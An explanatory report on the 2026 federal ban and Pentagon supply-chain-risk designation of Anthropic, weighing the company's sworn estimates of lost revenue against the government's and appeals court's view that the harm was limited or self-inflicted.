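# The commercial effects on Anthropic of the 2026 federal ban and Pentagon blacklist

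## The ban, the blacklist and Anthropic's business in February 2026

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, founded in 2021 by former employees of OpenAI. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology (the federal ban). Within days the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply chain risk (commonly called the blacklist). This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier's products. Officials had typically reserved it for firms from countries that the United States regards as adversaries. Anthropic sued, and told the courts that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In November it completed the largest stock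 market listing on record. How much the measures hurt its business in between is disputed, and depends heavily on who was buying from Anthropic in February 2026 and how far the orders reached.

### What Anthropic sells, and how it reached the Pentagon

Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text). It answers questions, drafts documents and writes computer code. The public uses it through a chat app. Businesses buy subscriptions for their staff, or connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface (an API) and pay for what they use. Claude Code has made the company a market leader in assistants for programmers.

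Most of the companies relevant here have no obvious military business. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In February, Anthropic (2026) said its customers included eight of the ten largest American companies, and that more than 500 customers each spent over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. Customers can also get Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because Amazon also does business with the Pentagon, an order aimed at military contractors could affect much of Anthropic's civilian business.

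Anthropic makes a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security agencies. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes them as refusing less often when given classified material and as better at handling intelligence documents and languages important to national security. Only people who work in classified environments may use them.

The Pentagon got Claude largely through other companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the dispute in August 2026, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) set out the facts that neither side contested. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Once Anthropic had handed over the model, it could not see what the military typed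 into Claude, alter the model or shut it down. One partner was Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to defence and intelligence agencies. In a July 2025 announcement, Anthropic described Claude as part of Palantir's workflows on classified networks, with Claude Gov running on Amazon's cloud. It also reported an agreement with the Pentagon itself, with a ceiling of $200 million.

Money connected with the military could reach Anthropic in three ways. The Pentagon could pay it directly. A contractor could pay for Claude as a component of something it was building for the Pentagon. Or a contractor could pay to use Claude in its own offices for work unrelated to the military. The government's orders left this last kind of business most in doubt.

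### The two limits

Anthropic sells Claude under a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with it. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a human in the loop. Both limits were purely contractual, and the District Court noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

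The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

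Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the refusal on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but argued that current AI systems were too unreliable to run them. He also argued that a promise to keep surveillance lawful was not enough, because the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable AI system could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

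Pentagon officials thought Anthropic was trying to take decisions that belonged to the military. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, later wrote that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He based this on a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control beyond the usage policy.

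The outcome seems to have mattered very little to the military's daily work. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the two limits had not affected a single government mission. The sides could not agree on who would set the terms for later uses.

### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. As an alternative, Hegseth raised using the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", rejected the demand, and offered to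 help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Talks continued until the last day. New contract language arrived overnight. That Friday, Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson, who said that the new language made "virtually no progress" and that its legal wording would let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

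At 3:47 that afternoon, Trump announced the federal ban in a Truth Social post. Agencies were to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but the Pentagon and others already relying on it would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic itself was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. This post, referred to here as the Hegseth directive, was more dangerous commercially than Trump's, because Trump had taken away one customer, the federal government, while Hegseth was telling many private companies to leave as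 well.

Anthropic responded the same day with its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, which told customers that Hegseth lacked the legal authority for such a broad order and that a designation could affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Under the broader reading, which follows the plain words of the post, any dealing with Anthropic puts a company's government contracts at risk. Contractors' lawyers had to decide over a weekend which reading to accept.

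Civilian agencies acted before receiving formal paperwork. That Friday, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, followed over the next few days. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified network.

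The formal designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law, is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon also issued a notice under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic had to fight two designations separately.

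The public learned of Anthropic's formal designation as a supply-chain risk on 5 March, when a senior defence official told Bloomberg that it was "effective immediately" (*Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). An internal Pentagon memorandum dated the same day gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and extended the prohibition to contracts with defence companies. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the Pentagon's letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message, written within hours of the two posts, that had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI.

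On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits. One, in the federal district court in San Francisco, named the Pentagon and more than a dozen other agencies and challenged the federal ban, the Hegseth directive and the Section 3252 designation. The other, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned the Section 4713 notice. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, asked to support Anthropic in the Washington case. The San Francisco court ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but the Washington court upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case.

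### The size of the company

On 12 February, two weeks before the ban, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $380 billion. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) ranked the deal among the largest private funding rounds in the history of the technology industry. A valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price investors pay for a share of it. This one was "post-money", meaning it included the new cash, so investors got a little under 8 percent of Anthropic for their $30 billion. The valuation would hold only as long as later investors were willing to pay a similar price.

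Anthropic said at the time that its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews got the company's formula from a person familiar with the matter, and Willison (2026) quoted it. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, multiplies one month of subscription income by 12, and adds the results. For example, hypothetical sales of $800 million to pay-by-use customers over 28 days and $300 million in monthly subscriptions would give $10.4 billion plus $3.6 billion, or $14 billion.

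A run rate measures the current pace of sales, and for a company growing this quickly it can be far from a year's actual sales. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. Sacra took the figure from Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. A run rate can also understate later sales. A $14 billion run rate equals $3.5 billion a quarter, but sales kept climbing, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $4.73 billion.

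Annual recurring revenue, which people often confuse with the run rate, is the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts that a company expects to continue. Customers who pay by use may not have committed to any future spending, and can spend less from one month to the next without cancelling anything. If companies did back away from Claude because of the ban, some of the loss could appear as lighter use long before any contract ended.

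In February, investors were paying about $27 for every dollar of Anthropic's run-rate revenue. That price makes sense only if sales keep growing very fast, so the government could hurt Anthropic without removing much of its current income, by making customers and shareholders doubt its future growth. Many people also expected the company to go public that year, which made the timing awkward.

Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $19 billion by the first days of March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*, which took the number from Bloomberg. If that figure was based on the previous four weeks of sales, it came almost entirely from business done before 27 February and would show little about the effects of the ban and blacklist.

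Opinion on the commercial effect was already divided by then. Anthropic argued in court that the measures, if they stood in full, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" as agencies and defence contractors left and other customers grew wary. Others thought the harm would be limited, because the government supplied very little of Anthropic's income and, as lawyers told Bloomberg for *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026), the law applied only to work on defence contracts. A third group thought Anthropic had gained more in reputation from its refusal than it lost from the ban. They could point to the "unprecedented demand" for Claude that Bloomberg reported among consumers in the days after Hegseth's post.

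## Anthropic's case that the harm was severe

Anthropic's claim of severe harm rests mostly on sworn statements filed with its San Francisco lawsuit on 9 March 2026, ten days after the federal ban. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated the total loss of revenue. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described individual customers who were hesitating or cutting back. A third executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from government sales. Because so little time had passed since the ban, the three executives mostly described money that Anthropic might lose later in the year.

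### Rao's estimate

Rao's team estimated how much 2026 revenue Anthropic could lose under different interpretations of the government's actions. On the narrow reading, which affects only work done for the Pentagon, Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court; CFO Krishna Rao says* reproduced much of his declaration.

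Rao thought defence contractors and others who depended on Pentagon money were the most likely to take the broad reading and avoid Anthropic altogether, and estimated that the company could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from them.

Such a company might leave even if its lawyers thought Hegseth had overstepped, because it can usually replace Claude with a rival model at some cost and inconvenience, while losing its Pentagon contracts could put it out of business. Booth, writing for CNBC, quoted Alexander Harstrick, managing partner at the investment firm J2 Ventures, who had seen this caution in practice. He said most of the firm's companies held large defence contracts and were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements".

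After adjusting for how likely each customer was to take the broad reading, Rao estimated that the government's actions "could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars" across the whole business.

An adjustment of this kind is normally an expected loss. For each group of customers, the analyst multiplies the revenue Anthropic expected from them by the chance that they read the measures broadly and by the share of spending they would then withdraw. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic expected $4 billion in 2026 from Pentagon-dependent customers, that half of them would read the measures broadly, and that those who did would withdraw 75 percent of their spending. The expected loss is $1.5 billion. Suppose also that companies with a little federal work would have spent $12 billion, and that there was a 10 percent chance they would read the measures broadly and withdraw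 half of it. That adds $600 million, for a total of $2.1 billion.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chance of a broad reading were 20 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second, the same calculation would give a loss of $720 million. Rao did not disclose the probabilities or the revenue Anthropic expected from each group, so outsiders cannot tell whether "multiple billions" was a cautious middle estimate or relied on quite pessimistic assumptions about customers.

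The estimate of "multiple billions" reasonably means a loss of at least $2 billion. If Pentagon-dependent customers alone accounted for that, and Anthropic lost 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from them, it must have expected at least $2 billion to $4 billion from them in 2026, and every one of them would have to take the broad reading. Either Anthropic's sales to these companies were very large, or Rao expected fear to spread to businesses with much weaker ties to the Pentagon. The phrase "across Anthropic's entire business" suggests that at least some of the loss came from businesses with weaker ties.

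A loss of $2 billion, about 14 percent of Anthropic's February run rate of $14 billion, would have been painful but survivable. A loss of $5 billion would have been about 36 percent of the run rate and more than Anthropic earned in all of 2025. Rao did not say where in this range the estimate fell.

### How customers and investors could frighten each other

Rao's argument rested on funding as well as the revenue estimate. Anthropic needed large amounts of outside money to stay in business, and Rao feared that the blacklist would make it harder and more expensive to raise.

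Anthropic had earned more than $5 billion since it began selling its products, spent over $10 billion on training its models and running them for users, and raised more than $60 billion from investors. It had also bought computing infrastructure through long-term financing, so lenders and suppliers had to believe it would be able to pay them for years. Rao argued that companies at the leading edge of AI cannot yet pay for the computing they need out of their own sales.

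According to Rao, when customers leave a company, investors see it as a worse investment, and their reluctance to invest then makes it look like a riskier supplier to other customers. With less capital, Anthropic could buy less computing power, which would make its next models weaker and give more customers a reason to go elsewhere. Rao warned that if the government's actions stood and this process took hold, the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse".

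This part of Anthropic's case best explains how a dispute over a $200 million Pentagon agreement might threaten a company worth $380 billion. It also requires much less legal force than a real boycott, because investors could understand that the law covered only Pentagon work and still worry that other investors or customers didn't understand this.

Rao had some early evidence of worry. Over the weekend after Trump's and Hegseth's posts, a major investor reported that the Pentagon had asked several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Another investor forwarded a market analysis that called the designation a "sanction" and concluded that no federal contractor could do business with Anthropic. Law firms were advising Pentagon contractors to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

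Rao also cited a Yahoo article as an example of confused reporting. It said Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to bar contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. But this was very close to what Hegseth had written in his post, which a customer could reasonably have taken at face value.

Rao described investors asking questions and passing on warnings, but none of this shows that an investor had refused to put in money. The prediction about capital was about what would happen if their doubts lasted. The company's fundraising later in the year can help show whether they did.

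### The deals Smith named

In a more concrete declaration, Smith reported that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted Anthropic, expressing what Smith called "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about the consequences of being associated with it. *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report published in The Standard, listed several of the cases.

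A financial services company paused a $15 million deal. Customers' demands for the right to cancel held up other deals worth $80 million. A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million and said the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit to more. This last example is particularly useful to Anthropic because the customer itself gave the reason. Companies often drop suppliers over price, performance or changes of plan, and a sale that stalled in early March might not have closed even without the blacklist.

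At a hearing on 10 March, Anthropic's lawyer Michael Mongan added that a pharmaceutical company had asked to shorten its contract by ten months. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, a Bloomberg story, reported that Mongan put the paused financial services deal at $50 million, while Reuters reported $15 million. The two reports may concern the same deal, since "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse in a courtroom. The $15 million figure is probably more reliable because it comes from coverage of the written declaration.

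Smith also described losses that are harder to add up. The dispute disrupted negotiations worth a total of about $180 million with financial institutions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the US Food and Drug Administration, which lost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected future sales. Because the FDA is part of a civilian department, this case shows the effect of Trump's order to all agencies more than any fear of the Pentagon. Three customers that were government contractors had also ended their contracts or received government instructions to do so.

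The paused deal, the deals stuck on cancellation rights and the halved contract come to $100 million:

| Smith's example | Amount affected | Position in early March |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services deal | $15 million | Paused |
| Deals held up over cancellation rights | $80 million | Unsigned |
| Financial technology contract | $5 million | Cut from $10 million |
| **Total** | **$100 million** | |

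Only $5 million of this was a definite reduction. Anthropic might still win the other $95 million in business, possibly on worse terms. A customer who can cancel at any time may spend as much as one who cannot, but Anthropic can rely less on that income when it plans or borrows.

Including the disrupted bank negotiations and the lost FDA sales raises the total to between $285 million and $380 million, depending on how much the $180 million overlaps with the smaller deals. These figures combine signed contracts, unsigned ones and hoped-for sales, some of which would probably have brought in money over several years.

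### From $100 million to billions

The $100 million is 5 percent of $2 billion, the low end of Rao's estimate of the loss. Even the most generous total, $380 million, is 19 percent. The customers Smith could cite therefore did not account for most of the harm Rao forecast.

This weakens Rao's forecast less than it may seem, because Smith was describing the first ten days and Rao was forecasting a full year with the measures in force. Large companies take time to review a supplier, consult their lawyers and move software to another model. Some customers may also have used Claude less without saying so, and Anthropic would have no record of a company that decided against Claude before contacting the sales team. Smith named only a handful of cases, but more than 100 customers had raised doubts.

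But the anxious customers had not necessarily left. If each of the 100 had cut its spending by $5 million, as the financial technology company did, Anthropic would have lost $500 million. A $2 billion loss would require an average cut of $20 million, or cuts by many more customers who had not yet complained. The 100 were a small share of the more than 300,000 businesses that used Claude, although they were enterprise customers and may have accounted for a far larger share of sales.

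Smith's cases are good evidence that the government's actions disrupted Anthropic's commercial business, including with banks and drugmakers that had no obvious connection to the disputed military uses. But they are weak evidence of how much Anthropic would eventually lose, because they fit a forecast of several hundred million dollars about as well as one of several billion.

### Microsoft's brief and Judge Lin's findings

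On 10 March, Microsoft (2026) supported Anthropic's case with a brief asking the San Francisco court to pause the Section 3252 designation for existing contracts. Microsoft had unusually direct knowledge of the problem because it is a major Pentagon contractor and builds Claude into products it sells to the Pentagon and others.

Microsoft pointed out that the Pentagon had given itself up to six months to replace Claude but given contractors no such period. They would immediately have to search their products for Anthropic's technology, then remove it, rebuild what depended on it and check that the new version still met the contract. Some might have to ask for contract changes, or for waivers where no good alternative existed. Microsoft warned that these reviews could delay all of the Pentagon's current technology purchases for the affected systems.

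Microsoft was also unsure what the designation covered. It argued that the legal definitions were broad enough that someone might apply them to products that merely made Claude available. Contractors did not know whether they could use Claude for tasks incidental to a Pentagon contract, or how other agencies would interpret the designation. They had little precedent to guide them. Microsoft knew of only one public order under related powers, and it concerned a foreign company.

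The most telling passage on Anthropic's losses is about work that the designation allowed. Microsoft wrote that continuing to work with Anthropic "even where permissible" would bring new risks and costs, because the government had labelled the company a threat to national security and might later try to ban commercial dealings altogether. Microsoft is a large contractor with expert lawyers, yet its position is close to the broad reading that Rao had described. Even a company that understands the law may be put off because it doubts that the government will stop at the existing restrictions.

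That doubt was reasonable at the time. Bloomberg, in the story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reported that Mongan asked the government at the 10 March hearing to promise no further retaliation, such as an executive order, before the next one. James Harlow of the Justice Department replied, "I'm not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue."

Microsoft was not a neutral witness, because it owned stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI and wanted to avoid the expense of rebuilding its products. Most of the costs in its brief would have fallen on contractors, and would have hurt Anthropic only if they led those contractors to drop Claude. Microsoft did not threaten to end the partnership. A week later, Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) reported that major partners and enterprise customers were not changing their contracts. A company may fear a supplier's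 legal troubles and still keep buying from it.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard the San Francisco case, accepted much of Anthropic's account. In her August order, she treated as undisputed that defence contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude and that many were looking for a way to end it. She made the same finding about contractors outside defence, citing the partner on the FDA project. She also noted the inquiries from more than 100 enterprise customers and similar concerns among investors. Lin concluded that the measures threatened to cripple the company.

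Several trade associations had told the court that their own members were affected too. They wrote that contractors were facing "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and had no clear guidance on how to handle products that already contained work done with Claude. If a contractor has to inspect everything its programmers have written with a tool, it has a reason to stop using that tool even where the rules permit it. This makes the fear Rao described more believable, although the associations did not estimate the cost to Anthropic.

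Lin's findings support the existence of harm more strongly than its amount. The government did not contest the main facts about customers, so nobody had to defend Rao's calculation in detail. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the government's conduct would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking out, which the government also did not dispute. A loss of a few hundred million dollars would have been enough to show this. In the order, Lin described the loss of "multiple billions" as something Anthropic "fears" would happen if the restrictions took full effect.

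### How much weight the forecast can bear

On 10 March, Mongan cited the estimate to argue that Anthropic could not wait for a decision, and Lin moved the next hearing from 3 April to 24 March. A company seeking a quick decision has a strong incentive to emphasise the worst plausible outcome. Rao was under oath, so the statements about what investors had said and done should be fairly reliable. An oath is less of a safeguard against an overly pessimistic forecast, especially one that covers only what the government's actions "could" do and includes no calculation to check.

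Exaggerating also carried a risk for Anthropic. If nervous customers and investors did influence each other, a public warning from the finance chief that billions were at risk could make both more nervous. Anthropic had been trying to calm them. Four days before the declarations, Amodei had publicly assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered, while Rao was estimating what customers might do if they feared it covered more. Still, Anthropic was assuring most of its customers that they would be unaffected while it argued in court that customers' fears might cost it billions.

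The federal appeals court in Washington noticed the tension when it declined, on 8 April, to suspend the separate Section 4713 designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced the order. The three judges quoted Amodei's assurance, wrote that the precise amount of financial harm was "not fully clear", and cited evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal. Weighing the company's interests against the military's, they described the harm as "a relatively contained risk" to a single private company.

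The same judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and that it had documented losses that might be significant, particularly if other agencies followed the Pentagon. A financial loss is usually not irreparable, because courts can award damages later, but Anthropic could not recover this money from the government even if it won. A fairly small loss could therefore qualify. The judges were also considering only one of the two designations, and the Pentagon had not used it to stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers. Their order is a reason to doubt that this designation alone would cost Anthropic billions. Rao had tried to estimate the combined effect of both designations, Trump's ban and Hegseth's post, and the order is much weaker evidence about that.

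Anthropic did not have to prove in either court that billions of dollars were at stake. To establish its right to sue, the company only had to show some injury. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Washington on 22 April, quoted an earlier ruling that "a dollar of economic harm" was enough, then cited the judges' own remark about potentially significant losses.

Rao's forecast of billions in losses assumed that the government's actions would remain in place, but most did not. Lin blocked the federal ban, the Hegseth directive and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, less than a month after Hegseth's post. The forecast was therefore never fully tested, and Anthropic's strong sales later in 2026 cannot prove it wrong.

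Anthropic nevertheless put the estimate before Lin again by mid-June, when it asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), dated 18 June, supported that request. The figures Lin quoted from Rao's refiled declaration came from the same numbered paragraph as in March and were unchanged: a loss of 50 to 100 percent of revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" across the company in 2026. Anthropic seems to have resubmitted the estimate without revising it, although it could by then have tested Rao's assumptions about how customers would behave against several months of actual sales. Lin's account of the harm, issued on 27 August, includes no such test.

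## The case that the harm was limited or self-inflicted

The Justice Department answered Anthropic's lawsuit on 17 March 2026 by arguing that Trump had cut the company off because it refused to drop its two limits on military use. By that account, any lost sales resulted from Anthropic's own decision. The appeals court in Washington thought the financial risk was contained, and some commentators thought the money at stake was small for a company growing so fast.

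### The customer's right to choose

Emil Michael summed up the Pentagon's position in early February, when he told the press that an AI company could not sell to his department and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things". Hegseth also contrasted Anthropic with its more accommodating rivals. The Justice Department made the same point in its March filing, writing that Anthropic's terms of service "have become unacceptable to the Executive Branch", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026).

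This is a quite ordinary commercial argument. A customer says what it needs, the supplier declines to provide it, and the customer buys from someone else. Anthropic also had three days' warning of the blacklist, and OpenAI quickly agreed its own terms with the Pentagon.

The government's legal defence depended on treating Anthropic's refusal as a business decision. The First Amendment limits how the government may punish speech, but it does not entitle a supplier to a contract on its own terms. Government lawyers called the refusal "conduct, not protected speech", in a passage quoted by RTÉ, and said that Trump had acted only after Anthropic refused. The D.C. Circuit accepted much the same account when it upheld one of the two designations in September. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract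 term the department "deemed essential".

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, had filed a brief on the Pentagon's side in that case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business," but he thought the military needed more certainty from a supplier it relied on for critical work. In his view, a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether its product will be available when they need it.

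Anthropic agreed with much of this. It told the appeals court in April that "the Department may choose its contractors" and said it had never challenged that right. At the hearing in May, its lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Dunbar objected to the designation, which damaged Anthropic's reputation with everyone else.

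Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made the same distinction in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued on 26 March. She wrote that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another vendor, and that the lawsuit concerned what the government did when it "went further". For example, she wrote, Trump's order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and Hegseth's post would bar a company with a Claude-powered customer service chatbot from being a defence contractor.

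The government's argument that a customer may choose its own supplier therefore explains some of Anthropic's reported losses much better than others. The Pentagon could have ended its own agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, without calling anyone a security risk. It could also have asked its contractors to build weapons software with a different model. The lost Food and Drug Administration project fits the argument less well, because the FDA had no part in the quarrel over weapons and surveillance, though the federal government was still the customer. The argument cannot explain why a financial technology company halved its contract, since that company was a private buyer reacting to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

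Government lawyers eventually stopped defending the widest part of Hegseth's post. According to Parloff's live notes from the San Francisco hearing of 30 July (*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026), James Harlow of the Justice Department said that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the purchasing decisions covered by the statute. Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, replied that the post was still public and still included an instruction to contractors not to do business with the company. Harlow's concession supports the view that most customers had little to fear, but it also means that the government could not justify the boycott as a choice about its own suppliers.

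Anthropic also might not have avoided the measures by signing. In a later filing, the government said it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery, regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin's August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the measures.

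That reading seems too generous to Anthropic. The filing was a lawyer's argument made months later, whereas in February Hegseth had said Anthropic could avoid the penalty by accepting the terms, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March. Anthropic could probably have avoided the blacklist, and the harm it caused, if it had signed by the deadline. But the government decided how severe the penalty would be, and chose one that reached well beyond its own purchases.

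### The appeals court's weighing of the harm

The most authoritative support for the limited-harm view came from the D.C. Circuit's 8 April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which granted a fast-track hearing but left the Section 4713 designation in force. Anthropic had asked for a stay, which would have suspended the designation while the judges reviewed it. In deciding whether to grant a stay, a court considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the stay, whether a stay would injure the other side, and where the public interest lies. The last two questions merge when the other side is the government. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the test is especially strict when the challenger wants to halt a final agency decision.

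The three judges found the legal questions novel and difficult, and did not decide who was likely to win. They ruled against Anthropic because it had not shown that the harm to the company outweighed the harm to the military.

The judges first described Anthropic's interests in the comparison as "primarily financial in nature". The company had also claimed that the Pentagon violated its constitutional rights by excluding it without a prior hearing and punishing it for speaking. The judges answered that a hearing would matter to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts, and that the company had not shown that the dispute had silenced it. The distinction mattered because courts are much more willing to let a company lose money during a lawsuit than to let it lose a constitutional right.

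The judges then questioned how much money was involved. They cited Amodei's assurance that most customers were unaffected, along with two signs that Anthropic had gained from its refusal. Amodei had told employees in a message that the public and the media saw the company "as the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. In a 9 March article in the trade publication Digiday, Scanlon suggested that the $200 million Anthropic had given up might prove to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spending in years.

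The app ranking and the Digiday article were thin evidence that new income would offset the losses Anthropic claimed. The ranking measured consumer downloads, while Paul Smith's declaration was about banks, drugmakers and other large businesses. The Digiday article contained only a prediction, published ten days after the ban.

On the military's side, the judges weighed the harm of a court forcing the Pentagon to keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during an active conflict. The Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular Claude updates, which came with built-in safeguards. The two sides had recently disagreed about whether the existing policy allowed certain operations, and Amodei had accused the department of "straight up lies". The judges were also reluctant to override the Pentagon on national security.

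The judges decided that a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances did not outweigh their concern about managing military technology from a courtroom in wartime. "Contained" seems to mean confined to one company and to money, rather than small. The judges did not dismiss the losses as speculative, and even a well-documented loss of billions might not have changed the outcome. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by Fox News, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", which fairly describes why the government won.

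Two weeks earlier Lin had written that the government's measures would "cripple" Anthropic. The two courts disagreed less than their language suggests, because by 8 April Lin's injunction had removed the measures most likely to frighten customers with no Pentagon work.

### Small sums and fast growth

Scanlon's remark about marketing made sense only because the $200 million Pentagon agreement was so small for Anthropic. Spread over two years, it was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the company's February run rate of $14 billion. Thiyagu Ramasamy estimated a loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue across the whole public sector, which is just over 1 percent of that run rate.

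The expected loss looks even smaller relative to Anthropic's growth. The company's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion by 12 February, an increase of roughly $115 million a day. At that pace, one or two days of growth could replace the government business Ramasamy expected to lose.

In court, the government also cited news reports from April and June about Anthropic's rising revenue as evidence that the blacklist had not stigmatised the company. Lin gave the reports little weight because they described business after she had blocked the measures.

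She was right about the measures she had blocked. But the Section 4713 designation remained in force through the spring and summer, and the press continued to link Anthropic with the words "supply chain risk". Strong sales in those months are reasonable evidence that the label and the surviving designation did not drive away many customers. They are much weaker evidence about what a boycott would have done if it had taken effect.

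The government also argued that some agencies had not carried out Trump's order by the time Lin blocked it. She replied that the legal question was what the agencies had been told to do. The government's argument is stronger on the commercial question, because an agency that kept using Claude was still a customer.

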